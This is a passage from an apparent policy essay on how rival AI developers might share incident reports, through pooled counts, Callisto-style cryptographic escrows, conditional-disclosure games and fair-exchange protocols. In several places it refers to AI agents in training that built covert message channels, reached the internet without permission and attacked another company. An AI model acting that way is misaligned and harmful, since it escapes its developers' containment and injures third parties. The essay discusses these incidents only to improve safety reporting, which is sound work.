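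However, rates based on a few incidents are imprecise. Four incidents among 25 companies in two and a half years give a rate of 0.064 per company per year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.017 to 0.16. The MIT team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies so that it could estimate what the failure of each defence costs. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) reports that the team later collected data from 84 municipalities. They rated the maturity of their backups at 84 out of 100, but of their incident response at only 21. There are thousands of municipalities to recruit, but only a few developers of the most capable AI models. Pooling, like anonymity, therefore works better for the many businesses that use AI agents than for those developers. This comparison leaves aside whether antitrust law would allow the developers to exchange such totals.

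Totals can also show which safeguards fail, as with the blocked ports. If several AI developers had incidents that their monitors missed while running, the others would learn that having a monitor isn't enough, but not why the monitors missed the incidents.

Pooled figures can count only causes that already have a category. If developers had pooled their figures before the attack on Hugging Face, using a form with a box for unauthorised network access, OpenAI's agents would have added one to that box's total. Nobody would have learned about the message boards or their possible origin in training. The form in the 25-company study recorded only incidents with financial losses, so one like it would have missed the warning signs of late May altogether.

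A count of a new kind of failure is useful only after somebody has described the failure. After OpenAI published its account, four other developers could have searched their own logs for improvised message boards and pooled their yes-or-no answers. A count of three or four would have suggested that the problem was common to the way developers train agents, and a count of zero that it might be peculiar to OpenAI. The result would have helped answer Pustozerova and colleagues' open question about which incidents generalise, without any of the four having to describe its training.

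## Release on a match: the Callisto escrow

A pooled count can show developers that several of them have had the same failure, but it doesn't let them read each other's reports. An escrow could let them do so when their reports match. Each developer would deposit a sealed report, which would open only if a second developer deposited one about the same failure. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for survivors of sexual assault, many of whom won't name an attacker unless they know they are not the only victim.

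### Why people wait for someone else to speak first

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed an agent that would hold complaints of sexual harassment and forward them only after receiving a set number about the same person. The paper gives two reasons why victims wait for somebody else to complain. A lone complainant is easier to discredit and punish. Some victims are also unsure whether what happened to them counts as harassment, and become more confident when they learn that others objected to the same behaviour.

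Both reasons apply to AI developers. The first company to admit that its agents attacked somebody gets all the bad publicity. OpenAI's on-call staff might have stopped the run in June if they had seen a report of a similar message board at another company.

Sealed reports are also better evidence, because one developer's account can't influence another's. If two developers independently blamed how they had trained agents to work together, their agreement would be more convincing than if one had read the other's explanation before writing its own.

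Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect of an escrow at a university where some professors harass between one and four students. Based on informal guesses by professors and students, they assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly. The escrow would draw away 5% of those and attract 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. For a professor with two victims, the chance of an investigation without the escrow is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With it, each victim complains openly with probability 9.5% and uses the escrow with probability 14%, so the chance is

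1 − 0.905² + 0.14² ≈ 20.1%.

Across all harassers, the chance rises from 27.3% to 31.2%. But for a professor with only one victim, it falls from 10% to 9.5%, because a lone deposit never opens. Nearly three-quarters of deposits stay sealed, and requiring three matching complaints instead of two raises that share to 97%. If 70% of victims would have complained openly without the escrow, it slightly reduces the number of investigations. The escrow is most useful where few people would otherwise speak up and most offenders have several victims.

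Actual match rates vary widely. In 2004, 773 people at Yale deposited 5,143 names of people they were interested in, and the system matched 856 couples, accounting for a third of the deposits. In Nebraska, litigants deposited 252 settlement offers with a state escrow, and only one case settled.

### Two points on a secret line

Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe a cryptographic version in which nobody can read a report until a second user names the same person. A user identifies the perpetrator by an email address, phone number or social media page. The user's browser turns this identifier into three secret numbers: a slope a, a key k and a label π. The first two define a line,

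Y = aX + k.

The browser sets X to a number derived from the user's account and calculates Y. Users who name the same person therefore get different points on the same line.

For example, let all arithmetic be modulo 101, and suppose a name produces a = 17 and k = 42. A user with X = 5 gets 17 × 5 + 42 = 127, which reduces to 26. A user with X = 12 gets 246, which reduces to 44. Anyone who has both points can calculate the slope:

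a = (44 − 26)/(12 − 5) = 18/7 = 18 × 29 = 522 ≡ 17 (mod 101).

Dividing by 7 means multiplying by 29, because 7 × 29 is 203, or 1 modulo 101. The key is then 26 − 17 × 5 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. The first point alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a slope that fits. For example, a key of 1 with a slope of 5 would also give 26, as would a key of 6 with a slope of 4.

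Callisto uses a prime slightly larger than 2^256 instead of 101. A user who reports the same person twice from one account produces the same point both times and so can't cause a match alone. A system that required three reports could use a parabola, because three points determine a parabola.

The browser encrypts the report with a fresh random key and encrypts that key with k. It then encrypts the result and the point in an outer layer that only a lawyer, whom Callisto calls a legal options counsellor, can remove. The database stores everything with the label π and checks for entries with the same label. When it finds two, the counsellor removes the outer layers, calculates k from the two points and decrypts both reports.

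### Protecting a name that anyone could guess

The label has to be the same for everyone who names the same person, so the browser can't mix in a random value. But if the browser only hashed an email address, someone who stole the database could hash every known address and look for matches. Callisto prevents this with an oblivious pseudorandom function, which scrambles the identifier with a server's secret key without revealing it to the server.

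A common way to build one works in the group from the Pedersen example, the powers of 2 modulo 23. Suppose the identifier hashes to 9 and the server's secret key is 7:

1. The browser picks a random exponent, say 3, and sends 9^3, which is 16.
2. The server raises this to its secret key and returns 16^7, which is 18.
3. The browser removes its own exponent by raising 18 to the power 4, because 3 × 4 is 1 modulo 11. The result is 4.

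This equals 9^7, so everyone who enters the same identifier gets 4, whatever random exponent they choose. The server receives only 16, which any other identifier could have produced.

Callisto divides the keys so that no single party can open an unmatched report written by someone else:

| Holder | What it holds | What it can learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two key servers with different administrators | One share each of the scrambling key | When a user logs in to file a report |
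| Database server | Encrypted reports and labels, but no keys | Which reports match |
| User | A key to their own report, written down as a string of words | Their own report |
| Counsellor | The key to the outer layer | Nothing in a report until it matches another |

Callisto's own staff cannot decrypt the identifying details, so a court that ordered Callisto to hand over its records would receive only encrypted text. The counsellors are outside lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects what they read.

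Rajan and colleagues note that someone who stole the scrambling key could test every likely name against the database, so two servers share the key. The servers also limit how quickly users can submit names, to stop someone without the key from running the same search. A malicious user could also submit a point that isn't on the line, so the counsellor's software tries different pairs of points until one produces a working key. If there are only two reports, however, one false point keeps both closed.

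The line does not protect against somebody who already suspects the right name, because any user who enters that name receives k directly, without needing a second point. Only the outer layer then protects a lone report, so a counsellor with a copy of the database and the help of one user could open it. The risk is small if the counsellors are honest, but it would be larger for AI incidents, because a rival can often guess what kind of failure a company has had.

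### Later designs and evidence of use

Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin (2019), in *Cryptography for #MeToo*, identified three weaknesses in Callisto's design. Callisto does not tie a report to the user's real identity, so a dishonest user could file several reports under invented names and force a genuine report open. A user working with the database operator could obtain any person's label and count the reports about them. The design also reveals to the key server when each user files a report.

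The WhoToo system uses group signatures, which prove that a registered user wrote a report without showing which one. Once enough reports match, several servers can cooperate to identify the signers.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing the escrow among several organisations, so that a minority of them can neither read a report nor identify its author. Each depositor also chooses the minimum number of matching reports, including their own, that must open together. If three people choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, nothing opens. If a fourth then chooses 3, the reports with thresholds 2, 3 and 3 open together, while the one with threshold 5 stays sealed.

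Rajan and colleagues replied that people find it hard to trust a group in which nobody is clearly responsible. They also objected to making users register their identities in advance, because the register would show who was probably using the service.

The evidence that such escrows work is limited. Arun and colleagues report that an earlier version of Callisto, which relied on one trusted operator instead of this cryptography, served 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. Visitors to the site were probably already more inclined to report, which would explain some of the difference. The current version, Callisto Vault, is open to anyone with an active American university email address. Culture of Respect's *Callisto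 Vault* page rates the evidence for it as "emerging". Arun and colleagues built a prototype of their system, while Kuykendall and colleagues only estimated how well theirs would perform.

### Matching incidents by their failure signature

An escrow for AI incidents would need something to match on in place of a name. This could be a failure signature, a short description of the failure in standard terms, such as "agents in isolated tests exchanged messages through an outside storage service". The exchange could work as follows:

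1. Each developer fills in the signature and obtains a label and a key through the key servers.
2. It encrypts its report with the key, adds an outer layer that only the escrow can remove, and deposits the result with the label. It also publishes a commitment to the report.
3. When two developers have deposited the same label, the escrow removes the outer layers and gives each developer the other's report.

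The two developers don't need the secret line because they entered the same signature and so already have the key. Callisto needs it because the counsellor doesn't know whom the users have named. An AI escrow could use it the same way if an independent analyst read the matched reports.

Callisto's users accuse someone else, whereas a developer reporting an incident would be admitting its own failure. In that respect, incident sharing between developers resembles the Yale dating escrow, in which people reveal something sensitive about themselves only to someone who has revealed the same thing.

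Agreeing on the signature would be difficult because two safety teams may describe the same failure differently, whereas two survivors can give the same phone number. Suppose a signature has six fields with five options each, and teams describing the same failure choose the same option in any given field 90% of the time. Their signatures would match only 53% of the time (0.9^6). Using three fields would raise this to 73%, but if unrelated incidents were spread evenly over the options, false matches would rise from one pair in 15,625 to one in 125.

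Callisto accepts a match on any one of several identifiers, and developers could do something similar. A developer could deposit six labels for each report, each leaving out a different field, so that two reports would match if they differed in at most one field. Two reports of the same failure would then match 89% of the time, and reports of unrelated incidents only once in 625 pairs. However, signatures would be easier to guess, because a rival would need to get only five fields right.

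Differences in severity are a particular problem for matching. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of one student who says a professor demanded sex in return for grades and another who complains about the professor's jokes. Releasing the two complaints together would leave the first student almost as exposed as if nobody else had complained. A developer whose agents broke into another company would gain little protection from being matched with a rival whose agent had only tried a blocked address. Arun and colleagues include the seriousness of the offence in the matching fields, which avoids such pairs but also misses pairs of similar offences that fall just on either side of a boundary between severity levels.

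Exact matching works best when two incidents involve the same object, such as the storage account that linked OpenAI's evidence to Hugging Face's. An escrow could match an account name reliably, but two developers whose agents misbehave in the same way may have no such string in common.

### Guesses deposited to probe a rival

A developer could deposit a false report to find out whether a rival has had a certain failure. Kuykendall and colleagues describe a similar attack on escrows for accusations. If an escrow needs three reports to open, a guilty man can get two friends to accuse him, and if it then opens, he knows that a real victim has reported him. An escrow between two developers is easier to probe because one false report is enough, and the prober also receives the rival's genuine report.

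Public events can make guessing easy. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. If the agents' developer had already deposited a report, another company could have identified that developer by depositing a made-up account of agents attacking someone during a test.

Arun and colleagues argue that every allegation escrow is vulnerable to probing, and that the ultimate defence is non-technical, such as making false probes a crime. Their system supports such measures by revealing who filed each report once it matches. Penalties should be easier to arrange for developers than for the public, because developers are few and can sign a contract. Suppose a genuine report is worth $10 million to a rival and the victim has a 50% chance of proving that the rival's report was false. The penalty must exceed $20 million to make probing unprofitable. The chance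 of guessing correctly doesn't affect this figure, because a probe that finds no match brings no penalty and stays secret.

A fee for each deposit, or a limit on the number of deposits, would also deter guessing. Ayres and Unkovic would also prevent depositors from withdrawing a report for a year or two. A developer that made a false deposit would have to leave it in place, and a genuine report could match it months later and expose the deception.

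The escrow could also require each report to include either proof that its log fails a recognised test or an auditor's signature. A rival could still provoke the failure in its own laboratory and deposit a real log. That would be hard to punish, although the victim would get a genuine report in exchange.

### The first report stays sealed

With a match rule, no developer has to be the only one to admit a failure. Two companies that discover they have the same problem can compare causes and jointly warn other developers, perhaps anonymously.

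The escrow's drawback is that it holds back the first warning until another developer deposits a matching report. Suppose one of five developers has deposited a report, and each of the other four has a 10% chance of suffering and depositing the same failure within a year. The first report then has a 0.9^4, or 66%, chance of staying sealed for the whole year.

A report opens only when a second developer reports a matching incident, so it can't prevent that incident. If only the two depositors can read the reports, the other three developers learn nothing. The rules should therefore require the depositors to send the others at least a description of the failure and its remedy.

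A lone depositor could also misread the lack of a match. If all five developers have the same flaw, but each of the other four has only a 20% chance of noticing and depositing it, there is a 41% chance that the first depositor finds no match. That developer might then treat a common flaw as unique to itself. Ayres and Unkovic similarly feared that authorities would take individual complaints less seriously once they became used to matched ones.

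Their simulation suggests using an escrow mainly for incidents that developers would otherwise keep quiet, such as near misses that no law requires them to report. An escrow would be harmful if developers used it for failures they would have disclosed anyway.

### Opening a severe report without a match

In the simplest override, which Ayres and Unkovic propose, a depositor can choose to turn a sealed complaint into an open one at any time. For AI incidents, though, that leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from disclosure.

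The escrow could instead set the threshold by severity, requiring two reports for a near miss but only one for an incident that harmed someone outside the company. Since nobody else could read the report, the depositor would have to state the severity and would have a reason to understate it. An auditor could check a sample of sealed reports, but the escrow would then have to give the auditor access to them.

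An escrow could also divide an emergency key among five trustees, any three of whom could open a report. They would need a way to know which report to open, such as a severity rating outside the seal, but that rating would reveal that a serious incident had occurred. A court could also order the trustees to use their key. Callisto avoided this problem by giving its staff no key and relying on attorney-client privilege to protect what the lawyers saw. That privilege might not protect developers in the same way, because they would deposit reports to inform a competitor, not to get legal advice.

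Any override also makes depositing less attractive, especially if its conditions are vague. A narrow rule, such as one that allows release only when people outside the company are still in danger, would discourage fewer developers. The escrow could also release only the warning and the remedy at first, keeping the training details sealed until there is a match.

But a rule based on harm would miss some of the most useful warnings. In late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. A deadline would have covered that case, because it opens every report, whether or not the report has a match. If OpenAI had deposited a report then, a 30-day deadline would have opened it about two weeks before the attack. A 90-day deadline would have kept it sealed until late August, when OpenAI published its full account anyway.

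## Conditional disclosure between two developers without an intermediary

An escrow like Callisto's needs key servers, a database and someone to open the matched reports. Two developers could try to avoid these by agreeing to swap reports directly, each on the condition that the other does the same. Game theorists have worked out when such a promise would be enough. Keeping the promise is harder, because one developer has to finish sending its report before the other does.

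### The sharing game

Suppose developers A and B each hold one incident report. A developer gains 5 from reading the other's report and loses 2 from the secrets it leaks by sharing its own. Each decides whether to share without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

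Each developer gets 2 more by withholding than by sharing, whatever the other does, so both withhold and get 0 instead of the 3 each would get if both shared. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player form of the collective action problem that keeps five developers from sharing.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided promise leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If A binds itself to share, B still gets 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. But suppose A binds itself to share only if B makes the same promise. If B does so, both share and B gets 3. Otherwise, A withholds and B gets at most 0. B's best reply is to make the promise, and the same reasoning applies to A.

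A developer that makes this promise never shares alone, so its payoff cannot fall below 0. However, neither developer is guaranteed to make the promise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that fixed choices that were stable in the original game remain stable when players can submit programs that respond to each other. If A's program always withholds, B can do no better than to submit a program that always withholds too.

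Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without a binding promise. Suppose each exchange is followed by another with probability δ, and a developer that withholds once receives nothing afterwards. Sharing every time is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average, while withholding gains 5 once, so sharing is better if δ is above 40%. But if today's report is unusually revealing and sharing it would harm its owner by 20 instead of 2, δ must be above 87%. The prospect of future exchanges is therefore least effective at encouraging developers to share their most sensitive reports. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a related effect in AI development, where the threat of a future race can give two firms a reason to slow down now.

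### A device that discloses on conditions

The sharing game assumes that both developers know what each report is worth. In reality, B doesn't know whether A's report describes a trivial fault or one that B urgently needs to fix. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies conditional promises between players with this kind of private information.

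In the model, each player has a type, which stands for everything it privately knows. Each player knows its own type and how likely each combination of types is, but not the other players' types. The players then play a "base game" whose results depend on everyone's types and actions. Before acting, a player can disclose its type to any other player. Disclosure is verifiable, so a player can hide its type but cannot pass off a false one as true.

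DiGiovanni and Clifton add a device that each player submits before the base game. The device decides whether to disclose the player's type to each of the others, and then chooses the player's action. It can base both decisions on the other players' devices. The devices that support cooperation follow three rules:

- Disclose to every player that has submitted the agreed device.
- If everyone has submitted it, take the agreed action.
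- If one player has submitted something else, disclose nothing to that player and take the actions that hold its payoff down the most.

These rules depend on which device a player has submitted, not on what that device will decide. Otherwise A's device could wait for B's decision while B's waited for A's.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main result is a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result that describes every outcome rational players could sustain. They prove that such devices can sustain a set of payoffs exactly when the payoffs are feasible and interim individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some rule for choosing actions, given everyone's types and perhaps a shared random signal, produces them on average. They are interim individually rational if each player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others acted to minimize its payoff without disclosing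 their types to it.

An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for games without verifiable disclosure, also required that no player could gain by lying about its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because a device can withhold cooperation until the other player verifiably discloses its true type.

In the sharing game, the worst B can do to A is withhold, so any feasible deal that gives each developer at least 0 qualifies. In one such deal, both share. In another, A always shares and B shares only 40% of the time, which gives A 0 and B 4.2. The theorem doesn't determine which deal the developers will choose. If each submits a device built for the deal it prefers, the devices won't match and neither developer will share.

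### When the evidence contains the secret

Developers with something to gain from disclosure might still not disclose unconditionally, because doing so could also reveal their vulnerabilities. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with an example of two countries. Country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If its army is strong, country 2 could prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover where its defences are vulnerable.

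Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 80% if it is strong and 20% if it is weak, so it accepts no less than 0.7 if strong and 0.1 if weak. If country 1 thinks both are equally likely, it gets 0.5 on average by offering 0.1 and risking a war, but only 0.3 by offering 0.7. It therefore offers 0.1, and a strong country 2 fights. If a strong country 2 admitted inspectors, the offer would rise only to 0.7, which is no better for it than fighting, and the inspectors would also see its vulnerable spot.

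A conditional device removes the problem. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device will then offer 0.8 and not exploit the vulnerable spot. Country 2 gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it could expect from a war against a strong army.

An incident report is hard to share safely with a rival when the passage that explains the failure also contains a capability secret. One example is OpenAI's account of how training for teamwork led to unauthorised communication. A developer could safely show a rival the full training record if the rival could bind itself to use it only for safety.

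### Programs that read each other

In the simplest version of such a device, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own. Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this in 2004. It is fragile because two programs with the same logic fail to cooperate if one contains an extra comment.

Caspar Oesterheld's alternative is based on the other program's behaviour. With a small probability p, his program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until a random draw makes one cooperate, and each program back up the chain then copies that move. If p is 5%, the chain has 20 levels on average.

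DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this idea to private information. Their program cooperates only if the other program would both disclose its type and take the agreed action. It discloses its own type only to a program that discloses in return. Because it must occasionally cooperate or disclose without checking, a cheat can gain a little, but no more than

u((1 − p)^−2 − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. In the sharing game u is 5, so with p = 1% the limit is about 0.10.

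A smaller p reduces the gain from cheating but lengthens the simulation. The simulation is guaranteed to stop once two random draws in a row are low, which takes 1/p + 1/p² levels on average, or 10,100 when p is 1%. The number of simulations also multiplies with each level, so a practical version would have to store and reuse results.

A player who shows its code may also expose its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and send out only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

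### What real companies lack

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their model as an ideal standard and acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to meet it. A company has no source code that a rival could read to predict what its board will do. Its nearest equivalent to a device is a contract, but courts enforce contracts slowly and only after someone has proved a breach.

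Verifiable disclosure is also a strong assumption. Commitments don't satisfy it, because a developer can commit to a false report. The model also assumes that everyone knows the possible types and their probabilities, but the incidents most worth sharing are often ones that nobody anticipated.

Developers could use a small program whose code both can read, such as a smart contract on a blockchain, to enforce only the exchange itself. But *PriME-Deal* (2026), a design for trading data, notes that a smart contract cannot directly force anyone to reveal a secret held elsewhere. It can only take money that a party has already deposited.

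### Why silence is informative

A rival or customer may draw conclusions from a developer's refusal to disclose information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that withholding information can reveal as much as disclosing it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* uses the example of a salesman whose customers assume that any information he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

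Suppose five developers have tested how well their safeguards contain agents, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. A customer knows the five scores but not which developer got which. If nobody discloses, the customer expects 50 from each, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by proving their scores. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 now has a reason to disclose. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 discloses too. The customer can then work out that the silent developer scored 10. Economists call this unravelling.

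According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the result applies if the sender can prove any true claim, disclosure is free, and the audience knows that the sender has evidence.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops if disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing the test would leak secrets worth 20 points to the developer. A developer with a score of 40 would gain nothing from disclosure, because it would be left with 20, which is also the average score of those below it. Developers with scores under 40 stay silent, so the customer cannot distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 35.

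*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) disputes that costs must have this effect. It describes equilibria in which the receiver learns all of the sender's information despite the costs, provided that the sender can also make costly statements that nobody can verify. Disclosure can even increase as its cost rises. These outcomes are possible, not predicted, but they show that the cost of leaks alone cannot explain a developer's silence.

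In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, a sender may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. If one developer in four has not run the test and cannot prove that it hasn't, developers with poor scores can pass as untested. If scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure is free, those that score below about 33 stay silent. The untested developers average 50, which raises the average for the whole silent group to about 33 also.

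Dye's reason is especially important for incidents. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incident, may have failed to notice one or may be hiding one. Because having had no incident is good news, silence conceals bad news even better here than in the example with test scores. An auditor who regularly searched each developer's logs could make it much harder to hide incidents by staying silent.

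*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that merely being able to disclose evidence can leave a sender worse off when the receiver would use full information to bargain harder. For example, once developers have a trusted channel for proving facts about incidents, an insurer could charge more to any developer that declined to use it.

### When bad news is also good news

In the test example, everyone agrees that a high score is better, but incident reports have no such obvious ranking. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, suggests that OpenAI's safeguards were weak but also that its model was very capable.

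Suppose a rival thinks a developer's model is equally likely to be strong or ordinary, and its containment equally likely to be poor or good, independently of each other. In a given year, an agent escapes with probability 20% if the model is strong and the containment poor, 4% if only one of these is true, and 1% if neither is. After an escape, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to

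(20 + 4)/(20 + 4 + 4 + 1) ≈ 83%.

The probability that containment is poor rises by exactly the same amount. A year without an escape lowers both only to about 47%.

A developer's gain or loss from disclosure therefore depends on the audience. A regulator may respond mainly to the poor containment, while an investor may be impressed by the model. A rival might copy the remedy, speed up its own research, or both. If some audiences reward an escape, a developer may want to disclose one, and its silence could suggest a weak model as easily as good safeguards. When the audience cannot tell which reports are bad news, there is no clear worst case at which unravelling would end.

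### A protocol for two developers

Two developers that do want to exchange reports could proceed in four steps:

1. **Agree on a template.** They choose the kind of incident, the fields, the file format and a deadline. They leave out release dates and other facts that could cause antitrust problems.
2. **Commit.** Each writes its report, commits to every field with a separate nonce and sends the commitments to the other. Neither can then adapt its report to what the other one contains.
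3. **Check.** Each proves what it can without opening the report, for example that its log fails an agreed test or that an auditor has signed the commitment. Either can still leave, having revealed little beyond the fact that it had such an incident.
4. **Reveal.** A sends its report and nonces. B checks them against A's commitments and sends its own, which A checks in the same way.

Each committed field should include the name of the company that wrote it. Otherwise B could copy A's commitments in step 2, wait for A to open them, and send A's report back as if B had written it.

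The reveal is the weak point of the exchange. Once B has received A's report, it has gained 5, and sending its own would lower its payoff by 2 and bring nothing in return. A purely self-interested B therefore won't send it. A can foresee this and won't open its report either, so both end with 0, as they would have without any cryptography.

The developers can reduce the temptation to withhold by splitting each report into ten parts and taking turns sending them. If the parts are equally sensitive, B saves only 0.2 by withholding the last one, and a modest concern for its reputation may outweigh that. But incident reports rarely divide so evenly. The cause may fit in one sentence, which each developer would prefer to send last.

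### Cleve's impossibility result

In a fair exchange, either both parties receive what they were promised or neither learns anything useful. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved a result that rules out fair exchange between two parties acting alone. He studied two computers that try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages when one may cheat.

Cleve considered what each computer would output if the other quit at a given point. Before they exchange any messages, these fallback results are independent. By the end they usually agree. Somewhere in between the two become linked, and because the computers take turns, one of them can calculate its own fallback result before it sends its next message. It can then continue or quit, depending on which outcome it prefers. If the honest computers agree with probability 1/2 + ε after r rounds, some cheating strategy shifts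 the other's result away from even odds by at least

ε/(4r + 1).

If they always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). With 100 rounds, the cheat can shift the odds by at least 0.12 percentage points. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds, and no number of rounds lowers it to zero.

If two developers could exchange information fairly, they could also toss a perfectly fair coin. Each would choose a random bit, they would swap them fairly, and the coin would be heads if the bits differed. Cleve showed that two parties cannot produce such a coin, so they cannot have a perfectly fair exchange either, however good their encryption is.

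Cleve extended his result to larger groups in which half the members cheat. He noted that other researchers had already found protocols that work when fewer than half cheat. Five developers could therefore in principle exchange reports fairly if at most two cheated, for example by splitting the key to each report so that any three could recover it. With only two developers, a single cheater is half the group, which leaves no honest majority.

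### Gradual release and timed commitments

Researchers have looked for protocols that limit what a developer gains by quitting an exchange early. In a gradual release, the developers encrypt their reports and take turns sending their keys one bit at a time. Suppose B quits when it lacks 59 bits of A's key and A lacks 60 bits of B's. If each can try a billion keys a second, B needs up to 18 years to find the rest and A up to 37. But if B has a thousand machines that each work at that speed, it finishes within a week.

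Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* solved this problem in 2000. A timed commitment works like an ordinary one, except that the recipient can force it open by computing for a known length of time. The computation starts with a number g and squares it repeatedly modulo N, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more machines hardly speeds it up.

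The sender knows the two primes, so it can skip the repeated squaring. For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77 and g = 2. Eight squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25 and 9. Powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 exponents, so the sender reduces the exponent 2^8 = 256 modulo 60 to 16 and calculates 2^16 directly, which is also 9 modulo 77. With realistic numbers, the recipient might need 2^40 squarings, which take about 13 days at a million a second.

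Boneh and Naor mask the message with bits from the last few numbers in the chain, so the recipient has to complete almost all of it to read the message. The sender also gives the recipient the numbers reached after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on squarings, and proves in zero knowledge that each follows from the one before. For a chain of 2^40 squarings, this takes only 40 proofs, and the recipient then knows that its 13 days of work will succeed.

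If A sent B a timed commitment, B could leave without sending one back and read A's report 13 days later. Boneh and Naor's protocol for signing contracts avoids this by starting with a much longer delay, such as 2^50 squarings, which would take B about 36 years to compute. The parties then take turns revealing values, each of which halves the remaining work. If B quits when it has a day of computing left, A can finish in about two days.

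Boneh and Naor could reduce A's disadvantage from a factor of 2 to about 1.6, but that takes roughly 72 rounds instead of 50. They also proved that a short protocol must be much less fair. If forging a signature takes 2^50 times as much work as making one, a party that quits a ten-round protocol at the best moment can have an advantage of at least a factor of 2^5, or 32.

Timed commitments also avoid Cleve's result on coin flipping, because his proof does not account for clocks. A makes a timed commitment to a random bit, and B must reply with its own bit before it could have forced A's commitment open. If A then refuses to reveal its bit, B forces the commitment open and the coin flip still counts. Two developers could use such a coin flip to decide who reveals first.

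The method has drawbacks for capability secrets. Anyone who obtains the commitment can eventually open it, so A should send it to B privately instead of publishing it. The delay also depends on the speed of the fastest available chip, which A can only estimate. And if B's system accidentally crashes halfway through the exchange, A must either wait or force open B's report.

### A referee for disputes

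An optimistic exchange involves a third party only when something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed one for signatures and noted that it could be adapted to encrypted data. For two incident reports, it could work as follows:

1. A encrypts its report so that only the referee can open it, and sends it to B with a proof that it matches A's commitment.
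2. B checks the proof and does the same with its own report.
3. A sends B its report in readable form.
4. B sends A its report in readable form.

If B stops after step 3, A takes B's encrypted report to the referee, who opens it. If B stops after step 1 and asks the referee to open A's report, the referee first requires B's own report and passes it to A. A must also be able to cancel an exchange that B never answers. Otherwise, B could go to the referee months later, when A no longer expects it. When both developers follow the protocol, the referee sees nothing and need not know that an exchange took place.

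This doesn't contradict Cleve's result, because the referee is a third party. The developers must trust the referee not to help either of them open the other's report early. But unlike the proposed SAFE exchange, the referee doesn't hold a collection of reports that a thief could steal or a court could demand. An outside law firm could probably act as the referee.

*Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes how a blockchain can replace the referee for assets that exist on the blockchain itself. For a report kept elsewhere, a smart contract could hold a developer's deposit and confiscate it if the developer missed the deadline. In the sharing game, the deposit would have to exceed 2, the loss from sharing. If B would actually lose 20 by sharing its report, and only B knows this, a deposit of 5 won't make B send it. The contract's records are public, so B would also have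 to prove to the contract that it had delivered the report without publishing the contents.

### Reports that nobody can value before reading

At most, these methods ensure that each developer receives the file the other committed to. If A sends a detailed account of an escape and B sends a report about a spelling error, the exchange is still fair in the cryptographic sense. *DEXO* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier data-selling systems, which provide a fair exchange but don't check the data's quality.

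In the sharing game, A should take part only if it thinks B's report has a more than 40% chance of being serious, because A loses 2 by sharing and gains 5 from a serious report (0.4 × 5 = 2). Developers with nothing serious to report are the most eager to join, since they lose almost nothing by sharing a trivial report. B's report is therefore less likely to be serious than A might expect from how often serious incidents happen.

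Gradual release and timed commitments work better for signatures than for incident reports, because anyone can check a signature and one valid signature on a contract is as good as another. A developer could spend 13 days forcing open a report and find it worthless, and further computation would not undo the disclosure of its own report.

A referee who can read both reports after a complaint is more useful, if the contract lets the referee judge quality and award compensation. The template then has to define a serious report clearly enough for the referee to apply the definition. Checks before the reveal also help. For example, an auditor can confirm by signature that the commitment is based on a real and serious incident, but not that the lesson will be new to the other developer.

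Repeated exchanges work even when neither developer can judge a report before receiving it, because each can judge it afterwards and stop dealing with a rival that sends trivial ones. Two developers could apply the same idea within one exchange. They would first share what happened and how they fixed it, then the cause, and finally the training details. After each stage, both could better judge whether the next was worth the risk, and a developer that received something worthless could stop, having disclosed only the less sensitive part of its own report.

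## What timing and size give away: the Meltdown embargo

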